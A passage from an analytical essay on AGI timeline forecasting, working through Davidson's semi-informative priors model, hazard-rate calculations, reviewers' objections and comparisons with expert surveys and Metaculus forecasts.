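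For the third clock, Davidson defines a trial as a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation that anyone has used to develop an AI system. To compare computation with research, he uses an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given level of performance by a factor of 44, which is equivalent to about 5.5 doublings of computation. Total researcher-years roughly doubled in that time, so he treats one doubling of researcher-years as equivalent to about five doublings of computation.

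The forecast then depends on future spending. GPT-3, the OpenAI language model that set the record in 2020, cost about $4.6 million to train. Davidson assumes that computation will become a hundred times cheaper by 2036. The chance of AGI by then is 7% if the most expensive training run costs $100 million, and about 12% if it costs $100 billion.

His central estimate for this clock is higher, at 15%, because he also includes estimates based on biology. One of these assumes that AGI was impossible until a training run used as much computation as a human brain does in two weeks. By his figures, developers passed that threshold only shortly before 2020, so the calculation excludes nearly all the earlier failures.

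| Definition of a trial | Low estimate by 2036 | Central estimate | High estimate | High estimate, start in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar year | 1.5% | 4% | 9% | 12% |
| 1% more researcher-years | 2% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| 1% more computation | 2% | 15% | 22% | 28% |

### The combined forecast

Davidson combines the clocks by giving each an initial weight of 30% and putting the remaining 10% on AGI being impossible. He then adjusts the weights for the 64 years of failure, which lowers the weight of any version of the model under which AGI by 2020 was very likely. This gives an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and a 20% chance by 2100. His low and high estimates are 1% and 18% for 2036, and 5% and 35% for 2100.

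Adjusting the weights matters most when the initial mixture includes very optimistic versions. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1,000. By 2020, the weight on 1/10 has fallen from a third to 7%, and the weight on 1/1,000 has risen to 56%. The chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4% with the adjusted weights, compared with 9.5% with the original ones.

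This is the same effect that makes the hazard of a mixed list of problems fall with age, applied here to a forecaster's theories about a single project.

Davidson also calculated how his forecast would change if AGI had not arrived by the end of 2025. His central estimate of the probability of AGI by 2036 would fall from 8.0% to 4.6%, mostly because fewer years would remain.

### Constant hazard and Lindy reasoning compared

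How much does it matter whether the annual chance of AGI falls with each failure? Suppose it started at 1/170, the rate for famous conjectures. Under constant hazard, the 64 failures have no effect, and the chance of AGI in the 16 years from the end of 2020 is

1 − (169/170)^16 = 9.0%.

With one virtual success, the annual chance has fallen to 1/(170 + 64), or 1/234. The chance by 2036 is then

1 − 233/249 = 6.4%.

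If AGI has not arrived by the end of 2026, there will have been 70 failures, with ten years left. The same calculations then give 5.7% and 4.0%.

The next table repeats the comparison for other first-trial probabilities.

| First-trial probability | Constant hazard, from end of 2020 | v = 1, from end of 2020 | Constant hazard, from end of 2026 | v = 1, from end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.6% | 1.5% | 1.0% | 0.9% |
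| 1/300 | 5.2% | 4.2% | 3.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/170 | 9.0% | 6.4% | 5.7% | 4.0% |
| 1/100 | 14.9% | 8.9% | 9.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/50 | 27.6% | 12.4% | 18.3% | 7.8% |

At 1/170, constant hazard gives a chance about 1.4 times as high as v = 1. Moving from 1/1,000 to 1/100, the two ends of Davidson's preferred range, multiplies the chance from the end of 2020 by six with v = 1 and by nine under constant hazard. The choice of reference class therefore matters far more than the choice between constant hazard and v = 1.

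The gap is small because AI research is young compared with 170 years. For the next year alone, the chance under constant hazard is 1 + n/N times the chance with v = 1. With 64 failures, that factor is 1.06 if N is 1,000 and 1.4 if N is 170. Davidson similarly concludes that decades of failure cannot by themselves justify a very low forecast. His own low estimate of 1% comes mainly from a first-trial probability of 1/1,000. With the v = 0.5 he uses for that estimate, 64 failures reduce the annual chance only to 1/1,128.

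The choice of clock also has a larger effect. The next table keeps the starting rate at 1/170, applies Davidson's growth assumptions, and converts each clock into years of ordinary research.

| Clock | Equivalent years of failure by 2020 | Equivalent years from 2021 to 2036 | Chance by 2036, constant hazard | Chance by 2036, v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calendar years | 64 | 16 | 9% | 6% |
| Researcher-years | 159 | 40 | 21% | 11% |
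| Computation, largest run $100 million | 193 | 37 | 19% | 9% |
| Computation, largest run $100 billion | 193 | 69 | 33% | 16% |

Switching from calendar years to the most generous computation clock multiplies the chance by 2.5 with v = 1 and by nearly 4 under constant hazard. The choice between constant hazard and v = 1 matters more on the faster clocks, where it changes the result by a factor of about two. This is because v = 1, unlike constant hazard, lowers the estimated chance of success after each failed trial, and more trials have failed on those clocks.

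The choice matters even more at high rates. If AGI had the 2.4% annual hazard of problems in the early issues of the Kourovka Notebook, the chance of reaching it by 2036 would be 32% with a constant hazard and 13% with v = 1. At the 6.3% rate for prizes, the chances would be about 64% and 17%. But a goal with a constant hazard of 6.3% a year would have had less than a 2% chance of staying open for 64 years, so AGI clearly didn't have such a rate throughout that period.

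The gap is also wider in longer forecasts. At 1/170 on calendar years, the chance of AGI by 2100, measured from the end of 2020, is 38% under constant hazard and 26% with v = 1. The median remaining wait is 117 years under constant hazard and 233 years with v = 1.

### What the reviewers objected to

Hájek and Strasser reviewed a draft that gave a final probability of 7.3%, which they thought was far too precise for such vague and subjective inputs. They wanted a wider range. In the published version, Davidson says precision beyond one significant figure is not meaningful and gives a range of 1% to 18%. That range still depends on his choice of weights and reference classes.

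Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, was uncomfortable with using a single probability measure. A coin we know is fair and a coin we know nothing about both get a probability of one half, though we should be much more confident in the first figure. The number of virtual successes, v, captures part of this difference. If two forecasters both start at 1/300, one with v = 0.5 and the other with v = 10, the first will lower their estimate much faster as failures accumulate. But the model still produces a single probability for 2036, which doesn't show how confident the forecaster is in it.

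The economist Robin Hanson opens his *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2020) by complaining that some papers make readers dig through the text for key assumptions, whereas an ideal mathematical paper makes them clear in the abstract and introduction. Many of the most important assumptions in Davidson's model are numerical inputs, such as the 4.3% growth rate for ordinary research and the exchange rate between researchers and computation. Davidson published an interactive tool that lets readers replace many of them.

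### Does a "first trial" mean anything?

A more basic objection is that 1957 should not get the highest chance of any year, because nobody could have built AGI then. Readers of Epoch AI's explanation debated this using the example of the light bulb. One argued that early attempts at any specific invention have almost no chance of success, and that the chance rises sharply once the prerequisites are in place. Ancient Greek inventors, for example, would not have made an electric light in hundreds of years of trying.

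Another reader replied that Thomas Edison's search for a filament was like a series of lottery draws, since he tested thousands of plant materials and would have found a good one sooner with better luck. The first reader answered that Edison's search came after most of a century of work on electric lighting, so a constant chance per attempt might describe his search but not the whole history of the invention.

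The objection is right about the early years, but the model does not depend on a literal first trial. Davidson points out that his formula can be read as a distribution of the total effort AGI will require, without any trials. The first-trial probability then only sets the scale of that distribution. He chose 1/300 largely because it gives a 25% chance of AGI within a century, a figure readers can judge without having a view about 1957.

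He also suggests moving the start date to a time when success had become possible, such as 1966. This excludes the years when success was impossible, but it makes the chance of success jump abruptly when it should rise gradually.

His third reply is a version of the model in which AGI requires several independent tasks. Suppose there are two tasks, each with a first-trial probability of 1/100 and v = 1. Each has about a 50% chance of completion within a century, so the chance of completing both is about 25%, the same as for a single task with a first-trial probability of 1/300. But the chance of completing both in the first year is only 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 300 for the single task.

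By the end of 2020, each task would have had a 39% chance of completion, and by 2036 a 45% chance. Given that at least one was unfinished in 2020, the chance of finishing both by 2036 is

(0.447² − 0.393²)/(1 − 0.393²) = 5.4%,

compared with 4.2% for the single task. With 100 tasks, it is 6.9%. The forecast for 2036 rises because the early years lose probability to later ones while the total for the first century stays the same.

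Davidson also simulated a model in which researchers must complete the steps in order. With ten steps, the annual chance of AGI starts much lower than the basic model's, overtakes it after about 50 years, and then stays within a factor of two. The basic model's unrealistic treatment of the first trial therefore does little to distort a forecast made in 2020.

This agreement depends on not knowing how much of the work is finished. After 64 years, the forecaster in isolation has to allow for the possibility that only one step remains. Davidson shows the effect of the number of remaining steps by giving each task a 50% chance of success on its first trial, as Laplace's rule does. If one task is unfinished after 64 years, the chance of AGI by 2036 is 20%. With two independent unfinished tasks it is 4%, and with three it is 0.8%.

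## How far the record applies to AGI

AI Impacts, which estimated a half-life of 117 years for mathematical conjectures, suggested that their waiting times may help to forecast when open theoretical problems in AI will be solved, to the extent that those problems resemble mathematical ones. AGI is a much larger and vaguer goal than a theoretical problem. It differs from a conjecture in at least five ways that affect a forecast, some of which suggest a shorter wait and others a longer one.

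### One start date, many definitions

Woodall's conjecture has meant the same thing since 1976, but people who forecast AGI have never agreed on a definition. METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, lists several. One from 1997 requires systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed and can replace human intelligence in nearly any industrial or military operation. OpenAI's 2018 charter requires autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Google DeepMind's 2023 scale has five levels of AGI, and METR notes that chatbots such as ChatGPT count as "Emerging AGI", the lowest level.

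The choice of definition can move the forecast date for AGI by decades. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that AI researchers surveyed by AI Impacts in December 2024 gave even odds that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. They gave the same odds that every occupation would be automated by 2098. A machine that could do every task could presumably do every job, so much of the 56-year gap must come from how respondents read the two questions.

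Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll of 103 researchers by the news site Cybernews. The poll defined AGI as a system that does a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. About 22% of the researchers said AGI already existed, and 4% said nobody could ever build it.

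An elapsed-time prior that counts from 1956 gives the same forecast for all these versions of AGI. Epoch AI lists this insensitivity to small changes in the definition as a weakness of Davidson's model. A forecaster can assign a lower first-trial probability to a harder version, but that adjustment is based on a judgment about difficulty, not elapsed time.

In defense of the comparison, mathematicians also disagree about which of Hilbert's problems are solved, and a forecaster can set a test for AGI in advance, as prize sponsors do. Ambiguity about what counts as AGI also matters less over long periods. With a first-trial probability of 1/170 and v = 1, the median further wait from the end of 2026 is about 240 years, so a few years' difference between two definitions hardly affects the forecast. That difference matters a great deal to someone asking whether AGI will arrive in 2028 or 2035.

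### AGI counts only when somebody builds it

Mathematicians can settle a conjecture by proving or disproving it. In Jin and colleagues' survey of AI-assisted preprints, 181 (35%) of the 510 problems labelled as fully resolved ended in disproof. Failing to build AGI doesn't prove that it is impossible, so if AGI is impossible, it will stay on the list of open goals forever.

The rate for conjectures therefore overstates the chance of success on a goal that may be impossible. Suppose that 35% of famous conjectures are false, and that mathematicians settle true and false ones equally fast. At a constant hazard of 1/170 per year, a conjecture has a 5.7% chance of being settled in the next ten years but only a 3.7% chance of being proved.

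The correction is smaller for someone who is fairly sure that AGI is possible. Davidson gives an initial probability of 10% to 20% that it is impossible. At the same constant hazard, 70 years without AGI raise that probability to between 14% and 27%, and the chance of AGI within ten years falls from 5.7% to between 4.2% and 4.9%.

There is also a good argument that AGI is less likely to be impossible than a typical conjecture is to be false. Human brains are physical systems that already do the relevant tasks, so the remaining doubt is mainly about whether people can build something comparable and whether it would be cheap enough. Davidson's definition includes a limit on cost, and the existence of brains doesn't guarantee that a machine could meet it.

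### Faster growth in effort

A typical conjecture may have received roughly the same effort each year, because the number of conjectures has grown about as fast as the number of mathematicians. AI research has grown by about 11% a year, so the yearly rate at which conjectures are solved is probably too low an estimate for AGI today, even if it was right in 1956.

A count of human researchers also leaves out the research that AI systems now do. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites OpenAI's report that the share of its research computing used to run coding models grew 100-fold in the six months before July 2026, so the share must have started at 1% or less. Researchers at Anthropic estimated that its model Claude Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive, though this is probably too high, according to the paper.

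We can work out what a fourfold increase would do to a forecast. Take Davidson's researcher-year clock with his central first-trial probability of 1/300 and v = 1. At 11% growth, the years to the end of 2026 amount to about 174 ordinary years of failure, and the next ten years add 25 more. The chance of AGI in those ten years is

25/(300 + 174 + 25) = 5%.

If every researcher became permanently four times as productive at the start of 2027, the same ten years would count as about 50 ordinary years, and the chance would be 10%. The effect fades because the increase eventually multiplies the total by four and no more. A lasting effect would require faster growth. According to the same paper, experts and superforecasters (people with unusually good records in forecasting tournaments) gave an 8% to 20% chance in August 2025 that growth in effective compute, which combines hardware with better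 algorithms, would triple by 2029.

Faster growth in research effort does not necessarily bring AGI sooner. If each advance takes more effort than the last, most of the extra researchers and machines may only keep progress from slowing.

### Visible progress and AI's own milestones

Elapsed time would add almost nothing to a forecast of AGI if we knew how many steps were left, as in the earlier example of a three-step proof. Epoch AI's explanation of Davidson's model advises against using the model when we know what fraction of the progress has been made. In 2022 it also said the model's near-term forecasts were too high because the model ignored how far AI systems then were from AGI. Many people now think the forecasts are too low because the model ignores how close AI systems have come.

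AI's own milestones are an obvious alternative reference class. The table gives rough waits for three of them.

| Milestone | Start | Reached | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the world chess champion | 1950, Claude Shannon's paper on chess programs | 1997, Deep Blue | 47 years |
| Beat a leading Go professional | 1968, first Go program | 2016, AlphaGo | 48 years |
| Solve nearly all of FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level mathematics problems | July 2025, best score about 5% | September 2026, 97.6% on a corrected set | 14 months |

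Three successes in 96 years give a hazard of 3.1% a year, five times the rate for famous conjectures. At that rate, AGI would have a 27% chance of arriving within ten years. But all three cases are successes, and benchmarks are also chosen to be within reach. A test that every model fails for thirty years can't be used to compare them, so designers look for tasks that someone can grade and that the next few generations of models might manage. Prize sponsors choose goals similarly, and the waits for their prizes are also short.

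AGI also requires success on many tasks at once, which can take far longer than success on one. Suppose it required ten independent abilities, each with a constant hazard and a median wait of 27 years. The median wait for all ten would be 105 years. If one advance delivered all ten together, the median wait would still be 27 years. Recent language models have improved at many tasks at once, which suggests that the abilities are far from independent, but nobody knows how far this joint improvement will extend.

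The 27-year figure is a forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. VentureBeat reports that the researchers surveyed expected AI to take that long to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Clay problems. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), experts gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve a Clay problem by 2040. By November 2026, AI systems had produced claimed solutions to two of them. Under a constant hazard with a median of 27 years, the chance of even one solution in the first three years would have been only 7%. If mathematicians accept either proof, both groups were much too cautious.

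Forecasts of general progress have recently erred in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored predictions against 18 months of results and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, AI experts had underestimated it less, and company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd is not a neutral judge, because he had argued for a significant chance of AGI by 2030, but he also judges his own forecasts to have been too slow.

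None of this measures how much work toward AGI remains. In the Cybernews poll, 52% of the researchers said AGI still needed a fundamental breakthrough, while 19% were confident current methods were enough. If the majority is right, rising benchmark scores may reflect progress only on the part of the problem that current methods can solve, and the part that needs a breakthrough may be much more like an unsolved conjecture.

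### Conjectures that AI has solved

Until 2025 the waiting times of conjectures were almost independent of progress in AI, but AI now solves some conjectures. The recent record is therefore a poor source of base rates for AGI. If AI raised the hazard for open problems from 1/170 to 1/17 a year, a forecaster who applied the new rate to AGI would get a 44% chance within ten years. But the increase would have come from AI itself, so it would not measure how fast people normally reach difficult goals.

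The same solutions are still evidence of what AI can do. They belong in the forecast as observed progress, and using them to raise the base rate as well would count them twice. AI Impacts' survival curve avoids this problem because it stops in 2020. Later catalogues will include such solutions, and *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) notes that OpenAI's October announcement of its mathematical results refers to "future releases".

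### How forecasts moved as the years passed

We can also ask how much weight forecasters have put on elapsed time in practice. Let S(t) be a forecaster's survival curve for AGI. If AGI has not arrived by age t, the median m satisfies

S(m) = S(t)/2.

As t grows, S(t) falls, so m must rise or stay the same. Learning only that AGI has not arrived can therefore never move the median date earlier. Under constant hazard, the date moves one year later for every year that passes, and with v = 1 it moves two years later. If the median date moves earlier, the reason must be other evidence or a change in who is forecasting.

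AI Impacts' surveys are the longest series. The medians below are the dates by which researchers gave an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. The last two columns show how the 2016 forecast should have moved if researchers had learned only that AGI had not arrived.

| Survey | Median answer | Expected under constant hazard | Expected with v = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
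| 2016 | 2061 | 2061 | 2061 |
| 2022 | 2059 | 2067 | 2073 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2068 | 2075 |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2069 | 2077 |

By the end of 2024, the median was 27 years earlier than implied by constant hazard and 35 years earlier than implied by v = 1. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the date for automating all occupations also moved, from 2164 in 2022 to 2116 in 2023. It then moved to 2098.

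Changes in wording probably did not cause this, since AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) used nearly the same questions as the two earlier surveys. Changes in the sample may have contributed. Portfolio reports that only 10% of those invited in 2024 responded and that the sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, adds that people who choose to work on AI may be unusually optimistic about it.

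The trend also looks different if it starts with an earlier survey. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which the median expert expected human-level AI around 2040 to 2050. The survey's definition, a machine that can do most human professions as well as a typical person, was easier to meet. Even so, researchers' median dates were about as early a decade before ChatGPT as in 2024.

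A median also hides most of the uncertainty. AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* recommends reporting a range instead, and gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103.

Forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, follow a less regular path. Anthony (2020) opened a question there about "weakly general" AI, meaning a single system that can pass a version of the Turing test, do well on a reading test and a school mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. A second question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), requires a more capable system, one that can pass a two-hour Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and do well on tests of knowledge and programming.

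| Date of forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | January 2026 | |
| December 2024 | December 2026 | January 2032 |
| February 2025 | | April 2030 |
| August 2025 | | July 2032 |
| October 2025 | October 2027 | June 2033 |
| March 2026 | | September 2032 |
| June 2026 | June 2028 | |
| Latest, second half of 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

In early 2020, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI was around 2051. Lifeboat Foundation's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023) reported that the median had moved 25 years earlier. The continued absence of such AI cannot explain that shift. In December 2024, October 2025 and June 2026, the median forecast put weakly general AI two years away each time.

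A constant hazard would produce this pattern, in which the forecast date moved one year later for each year that passed. The pattern doesn't show that the forecasters believed the hazard was constant, because they were also watching new models come out, and that evidence of progress may have offset the passing time. The latest median date from Metaculus is nine months earlier than the one from June, so the pattern has since broken.

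The forecast for general AI sometimes moved later too quickly for elapsed time alone to explain the change. Between February and October 2025, the median moved 38 months later. With v = 1, eight months without general AI would have moved it only 16 months. Forecasters must also have changed their minds for some other reason, or different people joined in. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* suggests that Metaculus may attract people with an unusual interest in AI. It also criticizes the definition for requiring robotics but not long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

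Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI in terms closer to ordinary work. The system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor. In April and May 2026, the median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system existed. Assuming they do, the median date for that agreement is 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

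The experts give AGI an 80% chance of arriving at all and, if it does arrive, a 50% chance of doing so by 2050. Together these give roughly a 40% chance of AGI by 2050. Interpolating between the panel's other figures, we find that the overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s, later than the widely quoted 2050.

Superforecasters seem to expect AGI sooner than they used to. In 2022, before ChatGPT, 33 of them gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2048 under Metaculus's harder definition, according to 80,000 Hours. The 2026 figures imply about 40% by 2047. The definitions and the people differ, but the institute also compared 264 panelists' answers with those they had given nine months before. On a ten-point scale of how much AI will matter by 2040, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89 and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06.

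Davidson's elapsed-time prior gave a 20% chance of AGI by 2100, compared with the panel's 80%. Moving from 20% to 80% requires evidence that is 16 times as likely if AGI arrives by 2100 as if it does not. Steady progress across many kinds of task could plausibly be that strong. If so, most of the panel's forecast comes from that progress, and changing v would have little effect on the forecast.

### What an elapsed-time prior can still do

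The main reason to keep an elapsed-time prior is that detailed arguments about AI have often produced dates that were far too early. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) judged that only one of five prominent forecasts had come true on time. The four failures included claims that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and that radiologists would be obsolete. The site picks the most publicized predictions, so its 20% success rate probably does not apply to careful forecasters. Todd's results show that careful forecasters have recently predicted dates that were too late.

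Elapsed time alone would not have given Simon reason for caution. In 1965 the goal was nine years old, and Gott's rule gave it a 69% chance of success within twenty years. A first-trial probability of 1/170 with v = 1 would have given 10%. The useful caution came from knowing how long other hard problems, the reference class, had taken.

How cautious to be now depends on how far we trust the measures of progress. A forecaster might read the benchmarks as implying a 50% chance of AGI within ten years, while the elapsed-time prior, at 1/170 and v = 1, gives 4%. Putting 90% of the weight on the benchmarks gives a combined chance of 45%, and equal weights give 27%. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* informally makes a similar allowance. It gives even odds that AI will be intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but leaves a 25% chance of a date after 2045, partly to account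 for the outside view.

The forecaster can then test the weights as years pass. If the weights started equal and ten years went by without AGI, the weight on the benchmark reading would fall from 50% to 34%. Those ten years would barely change the elapsed-time prior, which already made such a wait likely, but they would be strong evidence against any method that had put most of its probability on an arrival before 2030. Testing such a method requires its author to define AGI first. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, criticizes the *State of AI Report 2026* for not defining AGI in its last prediction for the coming year, "AGI 2027".
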